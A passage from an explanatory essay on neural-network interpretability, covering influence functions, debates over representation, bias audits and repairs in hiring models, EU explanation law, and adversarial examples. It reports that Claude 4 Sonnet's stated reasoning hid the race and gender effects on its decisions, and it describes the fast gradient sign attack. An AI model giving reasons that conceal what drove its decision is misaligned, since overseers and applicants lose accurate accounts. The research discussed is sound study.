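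A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on the code ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It scored almost perfectly at forming acronyms from either the first or second letters of words, but it wrote far more before answering when it had to use second letters, which is the rarer task. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may not show the same gaps.

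The follow-up also shows a weakness in this kind of explanation. McCoy and colleagues attribute the better scores to o1-preview's training in reasoning, and the remaining gap to its training in next-word prediction. That is reasonable, but the account predicted only the direction of the gap, so almost any score between GPT-4's and a perfect one would have fitted it.

McCoy and colleagues' account also explains averages better than single mistakes. "Annabeth" is a real name and "Annathon" isn't, so the training task explains that error. It doesn't explain "Prophetic", since "Copyright" is surely the more common word on the internet. The account is at Marr's computational level, and it leaves open what happened between the code and the answer. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4 calculates the two factors in the formula.

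Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) use the same code to measure a model's preferences in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Nothing in the strings favoured any shift, but each model had its own uneven preferences. They describe these preferences as a "prior", a set of probabilities that the model behaves as if it held, and stress that it isn't an object stored inside the model. In this experiment, their formula makes the prior little more than an average of the scores the model gave to each shift. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the prior can help predict the model's next answer, but it doesn't explain where the preferences came from.

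### Which examples the network learned from

A more specific explanation would name the training examples behind an output. The direct way to find them is to remove one example, retrain the network and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every sentence in a large collection. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output to explain, and L is the network's error. ∇L lists the slopes of that error with respect to each weight, and the Hessian matrix H measures how fast the slopes of the average training error change as the weights change. Dividing I by the number of training examples estimates how much higher the error on z′ would be if z had been left out of training.

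Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its prediction for every case, and its error is half the squared difference between the weight and the right answer. If the right answers for 100 training examples average 3, training sets the weight to 3. One of those answers is 13, and we want to estimate how removing that example would affect the error on a new case where the answer is 5. At a weight of 3, the slope of the error is 3 − 13 = −10 for the training example and 3 − 5 = −2 for the new case. H is 1, so the influence is 20 and the estimated rise in error is 20/100 = 0.2. Retraining without the example lowers the weight to about 2.899 and raises the error from 2 to about 2.207.

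The estimate is good because this model's error forms a simple bowl and training has reached the bottom. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, and their Hessians are too large to invert exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential texts were related to the output in more abstract ways. But a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, which suggests that the models' learning depended more on word order than people would expect from their fluent answers.

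Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to the approximations used, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

Retraining provides a stronger test. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied how small networks learn 15 grammatical patterns, such as the one that makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "herself" wrong. For each pattern, they ranked about 2.4 million training sentences by influence and set aside those that contained the pattern. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and trained the network again. Accuracy on the pattern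 fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern had little effect on the others, so their influence was largely specific to that pattern.

This is good evidence about large groups of sentences in networks of about 67 million parameters, but influence scores are less reliable as explanations of a single output. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that expressed a certain fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions picked those sentences out. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. They cite earlier work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among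 the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

A reliable list of influential examples would be the right explanation for someone who wants to correct the training data or pay its authors, and it wouldn't have to mention representations. But it wouldn't explain how the network uses what it learned. Dai and colleagues found that the influential sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the pattern in question. The list doesn't show whether the network represents this structure or relies on something that accompanies it. It also can't be used to distinguish between two networks that learned different procedures from the same examples.

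### Remembering and looking up

If GPT-4 had stored coded sentences with their solutions, there would be little more to explain. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman points out that this could describe the model's task, which is to combine words as the training texts do. It could also describe a method, looking up stored sequences, and only this second reading competes with an explanation by representations.

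Yetman objects to the look-up table explanation because a table can return only what someone has put into it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. The Othello network, however, made legal moves in games left out of its training data. A GPT model was no worse at naming colours after researchers rearranged all the names, and it did better than chance both before and after the change. Yetman infers that neither model was just looking up its answers, though he accepts that models do retrieve memorised text in other cases.

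The grammar experiment supports him. For each of the 15 patterns, sentences containing the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and for 14 of the patterns they made up less than 19%. So most of what the networks learned from was not a stored instance of the pattern. For a few patterns, the filter removed only sentences that used the test's own words, so some of the remaining sentences contained the same construction. However, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miyu Oba and colleagues in which models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

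GPT-4 decoded some shuffled sentences that it can't have seen, so it wasn't looking up whole sentences. But it decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones, whereas a system that shifted each letter back would have decoded both equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit". It may have relied partly on looking up individual words.

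A more flexible version of the view is harder to refute. Yetman imagines a translator that groups English words by the letter pairs they contain and gives similar words the same French translation. It has stored *chaton* as the translation of "kitten". The new word "kitty" shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and tt), so the translator correctly gives *chaton*. Yetman argues that this account does not compete with representational explanation, because the stored groups represent features of the input.

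His reply is fair, but it leaves most of the translator's behaviour unexplained. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and en), so the translator might well translate it as *chaton*. Its groups represent letters, not young cats. Calling the groups representations doesn't explain the translator's successes and failures until someone finds out which similarity it uses.

Yetman also argues by elimination that representation is the only serious alternative to look-up, but one of his own examples makes this doubtful. A driver who finds a school by a new route may have a map, or she may have a habit of always turning right and not represent the school's position. A network could likewise have a shortcut that works on new inputs. Yetman concludes that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has a representation, so researchers have to look inside. The look-up view is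 enough when a model recites a famous person's date of birth. When the model handles a new case, the view leaves open which similarities to old cases the network uses.

### Causes without content

Some philosophers accept that an explanation should describe a network's internal causes but deny that it has to say what those causes represent. Each unit responds to the numbers it receives, whatever they stand for. People on a distant planet might play a game with the same rules and notation as Othello, but with tiles instead of discs. If they had an exact copy of the Othello network, we might say that its activations represented tiles, but it would still produce the same moves as ours. The activations cause the output, and Yetman, who defends representational explanation, agrees that the information they carry "plays no causal role".

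In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich concluded from arguments of this kind that a science of the mind should leave content out. Frances Egan takes a milder view. She holds that a computational theory proper describes the mathematical function a system computes and the steps it uses to compute it. Content in everyday terms is a gloss that people add to connect the calculation with the ability they wanted to explain. In Marr's theory of vision, for example, one stage computes a function of the light falling on the retina. We call it an edge detector because, in our surroundings, sharp changes in light usually occur at the edges of things. In a very different world the same calculation might not detect edges, but the mathematical description would still be correct.

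Network A shows the appeal of explaining a network without internal representations. Its second hidden unit computes h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If each input is either 0 or 1, the unit is active only when both are 1, so we can label it "both". But if the first input is 1.1 and the second is 0, the unit's activation is 0.1, and the label is wrong because only one input is on. We can still predict the unit's behaviour perfectly from the formula, without the label.

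Nobody can read Claude's formula in this way. Researchers could simply report that replacing direction 4,117 with direction 902 changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Calling the directions "spider" and "ant" adds a prediction about other questions, for instance that the same swap should affect an answer about which animal spins webs. The prediction may be false, but researchers couldn't make it from the direction numbers alone.

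Egan can accept all this, since she thinks glosses are useful and researchers may need them to develop a theory. Her view changes the status of the word "spider" more than it changes the experiments. A stronger reply comes from Dretske, who held that content can explain why a system's internal states cause what they do. The Othello network's choice of move depends on its present activations, but gradient descent strengthened their connection to the move because they varied with the position of the discs. In this sense, what the activations carried information about affected the network during training.

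An engineer who only wants to change one output can therefore do without knowing what a network's internal quantities represent, but an applicant who asks whether a loan network relied on her income or her address needs to know what the relevant quantity represents. Egan would call the answer a gloss, but it would still have to be correct, and testing what the quantity varies with and how it affects the score could show that it wasn't.

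### No separate parts to cite

A different objection is that the individual parts of a network don't represent anything. Eamon Duede's *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* compares two kinds of scientific model. In a linear regression, each coefficient stands for the effect of a particular factor. A lattice gas model, which moves particles around a grid by simple rules, reproduces the large-scale flow of fluids, although most of its details correspond to nothing in a real fluid. Duede argues that a deep network represents its subject the way a highly idealised model like the lattice gas does. The network's inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but we have no good reason to believe that its units, layers or weights stand for particular aspects of those things.

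One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming chemical compounds. Researchers saw that its first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and inferred that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show. He also considers the idea that every unit and weight takes part in representing everything. If so, only the whole network could represent anything in particular, and what a single unit responded to would be an accident of training.

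Duede disputes the claim that people can read the structure of the world off a network's parts, though he doesn't deny that activation patterns are representations in the functional sense used in neuroscience. The Othello network is a small-scale counterexample to his view, because it has directions that correspond to the squares of the board, and editing them changes its moves as the rules require. Interventions also count against the idea that everything in a network represents everything. Suppressing the Dallas units in Claude hardly affected the units for naming a capital.

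These results don't answer Duede's worry about science. Researchers could check the Othello network because they already knew the rules. A chemist who hopes to discover an unknown mechanism inside a network has no known answer to check it against, and would have to test the mechanism in the laboratory.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that networks probably learn some human concepts, but he finds little evidence that single units represent them. In his view, part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of that concept and removing or changing it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions.

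The best-known evidence for single units comes from network dissection, a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues. It compares the region of an image where a unit is most active with the region people have marked as showing a concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Bau's group counted a unit as detecting a concept if its score passed 0.04. Two regions of equal size can pass by sharing only 8% of their area. The highest score among the group's examples was about 0.3. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". In a later study, removing units lowered accuracy on the related class by about 8% on average, but by 50% in one case.

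Freiesleben treats these small losses as evidence that the units don't represent the concept. The losses are weak evidence, because a network with 37 airplane units might work almost as well without one of them. He only guesses that removing all 37 would do little harm. His objection to the low threshold is much stronger.

Superposition would explain why single units match concepts badly even if a network does represent them. Freiesleben's definition allows for this, since a combination of units can represent a concept. He describes a method by Been Kim and colleagues that finds a direction separating images with a concept from images without it, then tests whether moving along that direction changes the network's predictions. Using this method, they found that image classifiers relied on red to recognise fire engines. The Othello directions meet both of Freiesleben's requirements, and the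 swaps in Claude meet them for some tasks. The circuit of about 200 units for subject-verb agreement comes closer to meeting his challenge about single units, but it shows only that the units do the job together, not that each one carries a human concept. His criticism holds against explanations that label units one by one, but not against those that cite directions and test them.

### What talk of representations adds

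Yetman thinks the main benefit of representational explanations is unity. In an example he borrows from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by one route today and by another tomorrow. If we say that the squirrel represents where the feeder is, we have one explanation for both days, whereas an explanation in terms of its neurons and muscles would be different for each route. Similarly, "Claude represented the country as China" explains its answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

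A single representation may explain much less of a model's behaviour than its label suggests, and researchers have to find out case by case how unified it is. Swaps of this type often failed on other kinds of question, and the direction for "Spanish" affected what Claude said about a text but not the language it wrote in.

The second benefit is that representations can explain errors: *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* says that they help to explain why a model fails at a task as well as how it performs it. But an error doesn't have to involve a false representation. Yetman mentions work on BERT, which often judged that one sentence followed from another if the two used the same words. Such a system would wrongly infer "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". It might have misrepresented which animal did the chasing, or it might have ignored who chased whom and correctly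 registered that the words were the same, in which case it misrepresented nothing.

The same distinction applies to GPT-4's mistake. It may have misread the coded letters of "Copyright", or it may have decoded them correctly and then written "Prophetic" anyway. Asking it to decode the word one letter at a time wouldn't show which happened, because it might use a different process for that task. Other questions about the mistake don't depend on the distinction.

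| Question about the mistake | What would answer it | Must the answer say what the activations represent? |
|---|---|---|
| Why are unlikely sentences harder to decode? | The training task | No |
| Which texts taught GPT-4 the code? | Influence scores, checked by retraining | No |
| Had it memorised whole sentences? | Tests on sentences it can't have seen | No |
| Which activations led to "Prophetic"? | Interventions on the network | No |
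| Did it misread the letters, or decode them and then write something else? | Finding activations that carry the letters, and changing them | Yes |

People who want to avoid similar mistakes may need only the first answer, from which they can learn to be careful with unusual text. Engineers trying to repair the model need the last answer, because improving how the model reads letters won't help if it already reads them correctly.

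Representations also let people explain a network in terms they already understand. "It detected fur" is easier to follow than a list of activations. But a familiar word can make an explanation plausible without making it faithful. Freiesleben gives the example of a researcher who uses pictures of basketballs to find a direction for "basketball". If the basketballs are the only orange things in her pictures, the direction may stand for "orange" instead, which she could check by testing it on pictures of pumpkins.

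## Does looking inside help to find and remove bias?

Banks, employers and regulators often want an explanation of a network because they suspect it of bias. (Bias here means unfair treatment of a group, not the constant that a unit adds to its sum.) Suppose a loan network approves 60% of applicants born in the country and 45% of those born abroad. Anyone with the decisions and the birthplaces can find this difference by counting. But, as in Zednik's example of the auditor, the count doesn't show whether the network used birthplace or something else that differs between the groups, such as income.

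The network may also have responded to a proxy, a factor that stands in for the trait. If loan officers used to turn down foreign-born applicants, and many of those applicants lived in the same few districts, a network trained on the officers' decisions could learn to give lower scores to applicants from those districts. Deleting birthplace from the application form wouldn't change that. A district may also predict repayment for reasons unrelated to birthplace, so calling it a proxy for birthplace is partly a claim about why it was useful in training.

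### The same application under two names

In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they sent employers fictitious résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. An auditor can run a stricter version on a network by submitting each application twice with only the name changed.

Suppose the decision changes in 12 of 100 pairs, 10 times in favour of Emily and twice in favour of Lakisha. Emily's interview rate is then 8 percentage points higher than Lakisha's. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, the name caused all 12 changes, because nothing else differed. We can establish this without looking at activations. If six changes had favoured each name, the interview rates would have been equal, even though the name would still have changed the decision in 12 pairs.

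The audit doesn't show whether the network treated "Lakisha" as a sign of race, as a sign of social class, or only as an uncommon name. It also can't reveal a proxy such as address or college, because these were the same in both copies. The auditor would have to think of varying them too. Her result holds only for the applications and instructions she tried.

Another difficulty with counting real outcomes is that many companies don't record each applicant's group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and allowed more companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. An audit with invented names avoids the problem because the auditor chooses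 which group each name suggests.

### The horse and the photographer's tag

In a well-known example of a hidden cue, unrelated to discrimination, an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes this case among others. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioner.

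The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a collection gathered automatically from the website Flickr and used for a public contest. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and contestants overlooked the tags for many years. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the classifier's high accuracy did not show how it worked. A map of the pixels that influenced the classifier's decision could reveal its use of the tag from a single photograph.

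*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) used the same collection to study networks whose weights have probability distributions, which lets researchers draw many versions of a network and make a map for each. For the horse class, 95% of the maps gave the watermark a large contribution. In another photograph, the method marked the person riding the horse. A watermark is clearly irrelevant to whether an animal is a horse. Whether a rider is also irrelevant is harder to judge, because riders tend to sit on horses, and no map can settle the question.

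### Cues that nobody suspects

Such stories may make explanation methods look better at exposing hidden cues than they are, because they describe successes, with cues that were easy to recognise once somebody saw them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the methods for the case where an engineer receives a finished model and doesn't know what might be wrong with it.

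The researchers made faulty models on purpose. In one task, a network estimated children's ages from x-rays of their hands, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image from the youngest group as a cue. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They did the same with knee x-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images the model had placed in another class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and sound if fewer than 10% did so for every cue.

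The researchers then applied four kinds of saliency map. When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the maps usually highlighted it. Their similarity (where 1 means identical) to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across the three tasks. But the maps often highlighted the tag for models that ignored it too. In the dog task, maps made from plain gradients scored 0.76 for a model that ignored the tag and only 0.71 for one that relied on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

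An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one. For three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps of such images had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 to the sound model's, so the fault had changed the maps. But this difference is little use to an engineer who has no sound model for comparison and can't see a tag in a picture that doesn't contain it. Testing for named concepts, as Been Kim's method does, could detect the tag or the stripes only if someone thought to test for them. The scores for ordinary medical concepts didn't reveal the fault.

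In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. Without a warning, people who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and people who also saw explanations gave it a 3. The explanations made them more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and people who saw a ranking of influential training examples also gave the sound model a 3. Among those who were warned, only people using the concept method gave the faulty model a 2.

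*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the cue, and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective. Auditors also have an advantage over the people in Adebayo's study, because they already suspect race and sex. But they are much less likely to suspect every proxy, and a proxy in a résumé may be spread over many harmless-looking words, more like the blur than the tag.

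### Professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues looked for unwanted cues in a network's internal parts instead of its inputs. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

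The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that used only gender would get half of the professions right, and the predictions of one that ignored gender would match gender half of the time. The original classifier got 61.9% of the professions right and its predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a circuit of 67 directions that contributed to the classifier's answers. For each direction, they read the texts in which it was most active and checked which words it made more likely. They judged that 55 had nothing to do with the profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

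| Classifier | Profession correct | Agreement with gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 directions removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 directions removed, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 single units removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training used the original biographies of male professors and female nurses, and the classifier still didn't go back to relying on gender. The result is close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data, which the researchers had not used for the repair. Removing single units worked much less well, even though the researchers chose those units with the help of the balanced labels. (Arora and colleagues later found that single units do much better in circuits when researchers read them at an earlier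 point in the calculation, so this comparison may not be final.)

Someone could probably have found the bias without looking inside the model, by changing "he" to "she" in a few biographies. The method was more useful for removing the bias, because it needed no examples of male nurses or female professors. It could in principle expose a cue that nobody had thought of, but this experiment tested that only weakly, because the researchers had planted the cue. The experiment also used a very small model and only two professions. Anything the sparse autoencoder misses also stays hidden from the person judging the directions.

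### A trait that a network carries but doesn't use

The repaired classifier's answers hardly depended on gender, but a probe might still have found gender in its activations. A language model that reads a résumé will often represent the applicant's gender, if only to choose the right pronoun, but may not use it in its decision.

Suppose networks C and D each have a layer that stores an applicant's experience as a number e and gender as a number g, which is 4 for men and 6 for women. C gives the score e, and D gives the score e + 0.5g. A probe can read gender perfectly from both. For a man and a woman who both have an experience of 7, C gives each a score of 7, but D gives the man 9 and the woman 10. Submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's name would show that D treats them differently.

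The example also shows how to remove the influence. If we set g to 5, halfway between the two groups' values, D gives both applicants 9.5. Setting g to 0 would also treat them equally, but both would get 7. With a pass mark of 8, both would then fail, even though D would have accepted them without the edit. They fail because the edit gives the later calculation a value it never normally receives.

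### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this kind of edit to language models that screen job applicants. They used real résumés from the IT sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and compared how often a model recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination laws.

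The instructions worked with simple prompts, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with just yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

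Wherever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently. Auditors face a problem whatever the size of the gaps, because a model that passes an audit with one prompt may fail it with another.

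The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the bias. The researchers picked out 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks needed a direction for race and another for gender. They ran four open models on short invented scenarios that named people from different groups. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, divided by how much each activation normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. If u is the resulting direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit changes a vector of activations v to

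v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

In network D, u is (0, 1) and b is 5, so the vector (7, 6) becomes (7, 5). The researchers made this change for both traits, at every layer and every word. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, in the realistic settings where the instructions had failed.

A further test used colleges as a proxy for race. The researchers removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, and Georgetown and Emory are mostly White institutions in the same cities. Models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, but an audit alone can't show why, since colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach. The same edit reduced this gap too, although the researchers had found the race direction from a separate set of texts. This is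 good evidence that the models were responding to race, and inputs and outputs alone would not easily have provided it. It isn't conclusive, because the race direction might also reflect class or prestige.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than half a point for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. Setting the directions to zero instead of to the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

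Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan searched for race representations in smaller models with a different method. Karvonen and Marks report that the resulting edit reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly on prompts in a different format. Karvonen and Marks's own tests left out detailed job descriptions and considered only two racial groups and two genders. They measured bias as a difference between interview rates, so a gap near zero could hide individual decisions that changed in opposite directions, as in the case of the six and six.

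In these experiments, changing the names revealed the bias and editing the activations reduced it, but neither method explained where the bias came from. The edit required finding a direction in the activations that represented race and affected the decision, but it didn't require knowing the steps by which that direction affected the decision. An outside auditor couldn't have made this edit on GPT-4o or Claude, because it requires access to the activations.

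### What the law accepts as an explanation

A rejected applicant usually can't run an audit or read activations, so she depends on what the law obliges the company to tell her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy, but the score it sent her suggested very good credit. It also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

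European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the company should disclose its mathematical formula. But according to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people couldn't easily understand it. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

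The judgment therefore doesn't require an account of a network's internal representations, and it rejects the complete record of the calculation, which would be the most faithful explanation. But the words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. An explanation based on equal weights, however reasonable it sounded, would fail if the assessment had worked differently. If the company claims the relevant information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

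Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person relies on an AI system's output. The current text, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page for *Article 86*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The text doesn't mention the system's inner workings.

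It is less clear when people can use this right. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since changed the timetable, but the amended version, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps that date for every provision without its own date, including Article 86. However, the rules that classify uses such as recruitment as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, the right is already in force but may have no systems to apply to until then. The EU also exempted high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

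Under either rule, a company could give the applicant a valid explanation without examining any activations. It might tell her that she would have got the contract with a higher income, and that a man with otherwise identical data would also have been turned down. The company can check both by running the system on altered data. If she asks whether her district counted against her as a stand-in for her birthplace, changing the district could show only that it affected the decision. To find out why, the company could test whether editing a direction for birthplace in the activations removes the effect, as the researchers did for race with the colleges.

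## Do adversarial inputs have to be explained by what a network represents?

People also want explanations of networks because of adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong. In a famous example, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after each pixel has changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. People still see the same panda. Some of the main explanations of adversarial inputs don't mention representations at all, though it is natural to conclude from such examples that the network represents pandas very differently from us and that an explanation has to describe the difference.

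### How small changes add up

The panda comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method for making such inputs:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image and J is the network's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the slope of that error with respect to each pixel, much as a saliency map gives the slopes of the output. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error.

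A linear classifier could multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, add up the results, and answer "dog" if the total is positive. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 3. Moving every pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, to −2, so the classifier answers "not a dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.05. With more pixels, even smaller changes would be enough to change the answer.

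Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. This classifier has no hidden layer, so its mistakes can't be due to a hidden representation. The paper argues that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers choose units that behave almost linearly in order to make training easier. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (The changes to the digits were quite large, a quarter of the range from blank to ink, but people can still read them.)

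*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by finding where a network's output bends along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version. The two images lay on different linear pieces of the function, and the output bent more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result shows that the network isn't linear between the two images, but an output with many slight bends can still rise steadily, so small changes could still add up. A larger gap in the linear explanation is that it doesn't account for why the error is so steep in some directions and not in others.

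Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that also leaves out the network's internals. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph made up of 3,072 numbers. They adjusted many images of random noise until a classifier was more than 90% confident that each belonged to a given class. By one measure of effective dimension, the images generated this way for a standard network varied in about 3,060 independent ways within a class, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that class. Most of the generated images look like noise to people. If the images classified as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, there is one close to every photograph of a dog, and an attacker can reach it with a small change to the photograph.

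The same researchers compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional classes were harder to fool. This is a correlation, and the training that made the networks harder to fool may have lowered the dimension as a side effect. The truth of their explanation, like that of the linear one, doesn't depend on what the hidden units represent.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

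Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has changed the input in the most harmful way allowed. Suppose a pattern measures 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 without visibly changing the picture. The pattern is useful but not robust, because the attacker can flip its sign. If it instead measured 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker could shift it by only 0.1, it would be both useful and robust.

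To show that the non-robust patterns are useful on their own, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a ship, then labelled it "ship". They trained a new network on thousands of these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they picked the wrong class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that gave every dog the same wrong label.

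| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gave the lower of the two results, but it is more striking because a network that had learned what dogs look like from this set would give every real dog the same wrong label, and so do worse than guessing. The new network must have learned a good deal from the imperceptible changes.

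The same idea could explain why an adversarial input made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same invisible patterns. The researchers trained five other types of network on the fixed-rule set. The original network's adversarial inputs more often fooled the types that learned more from this set.

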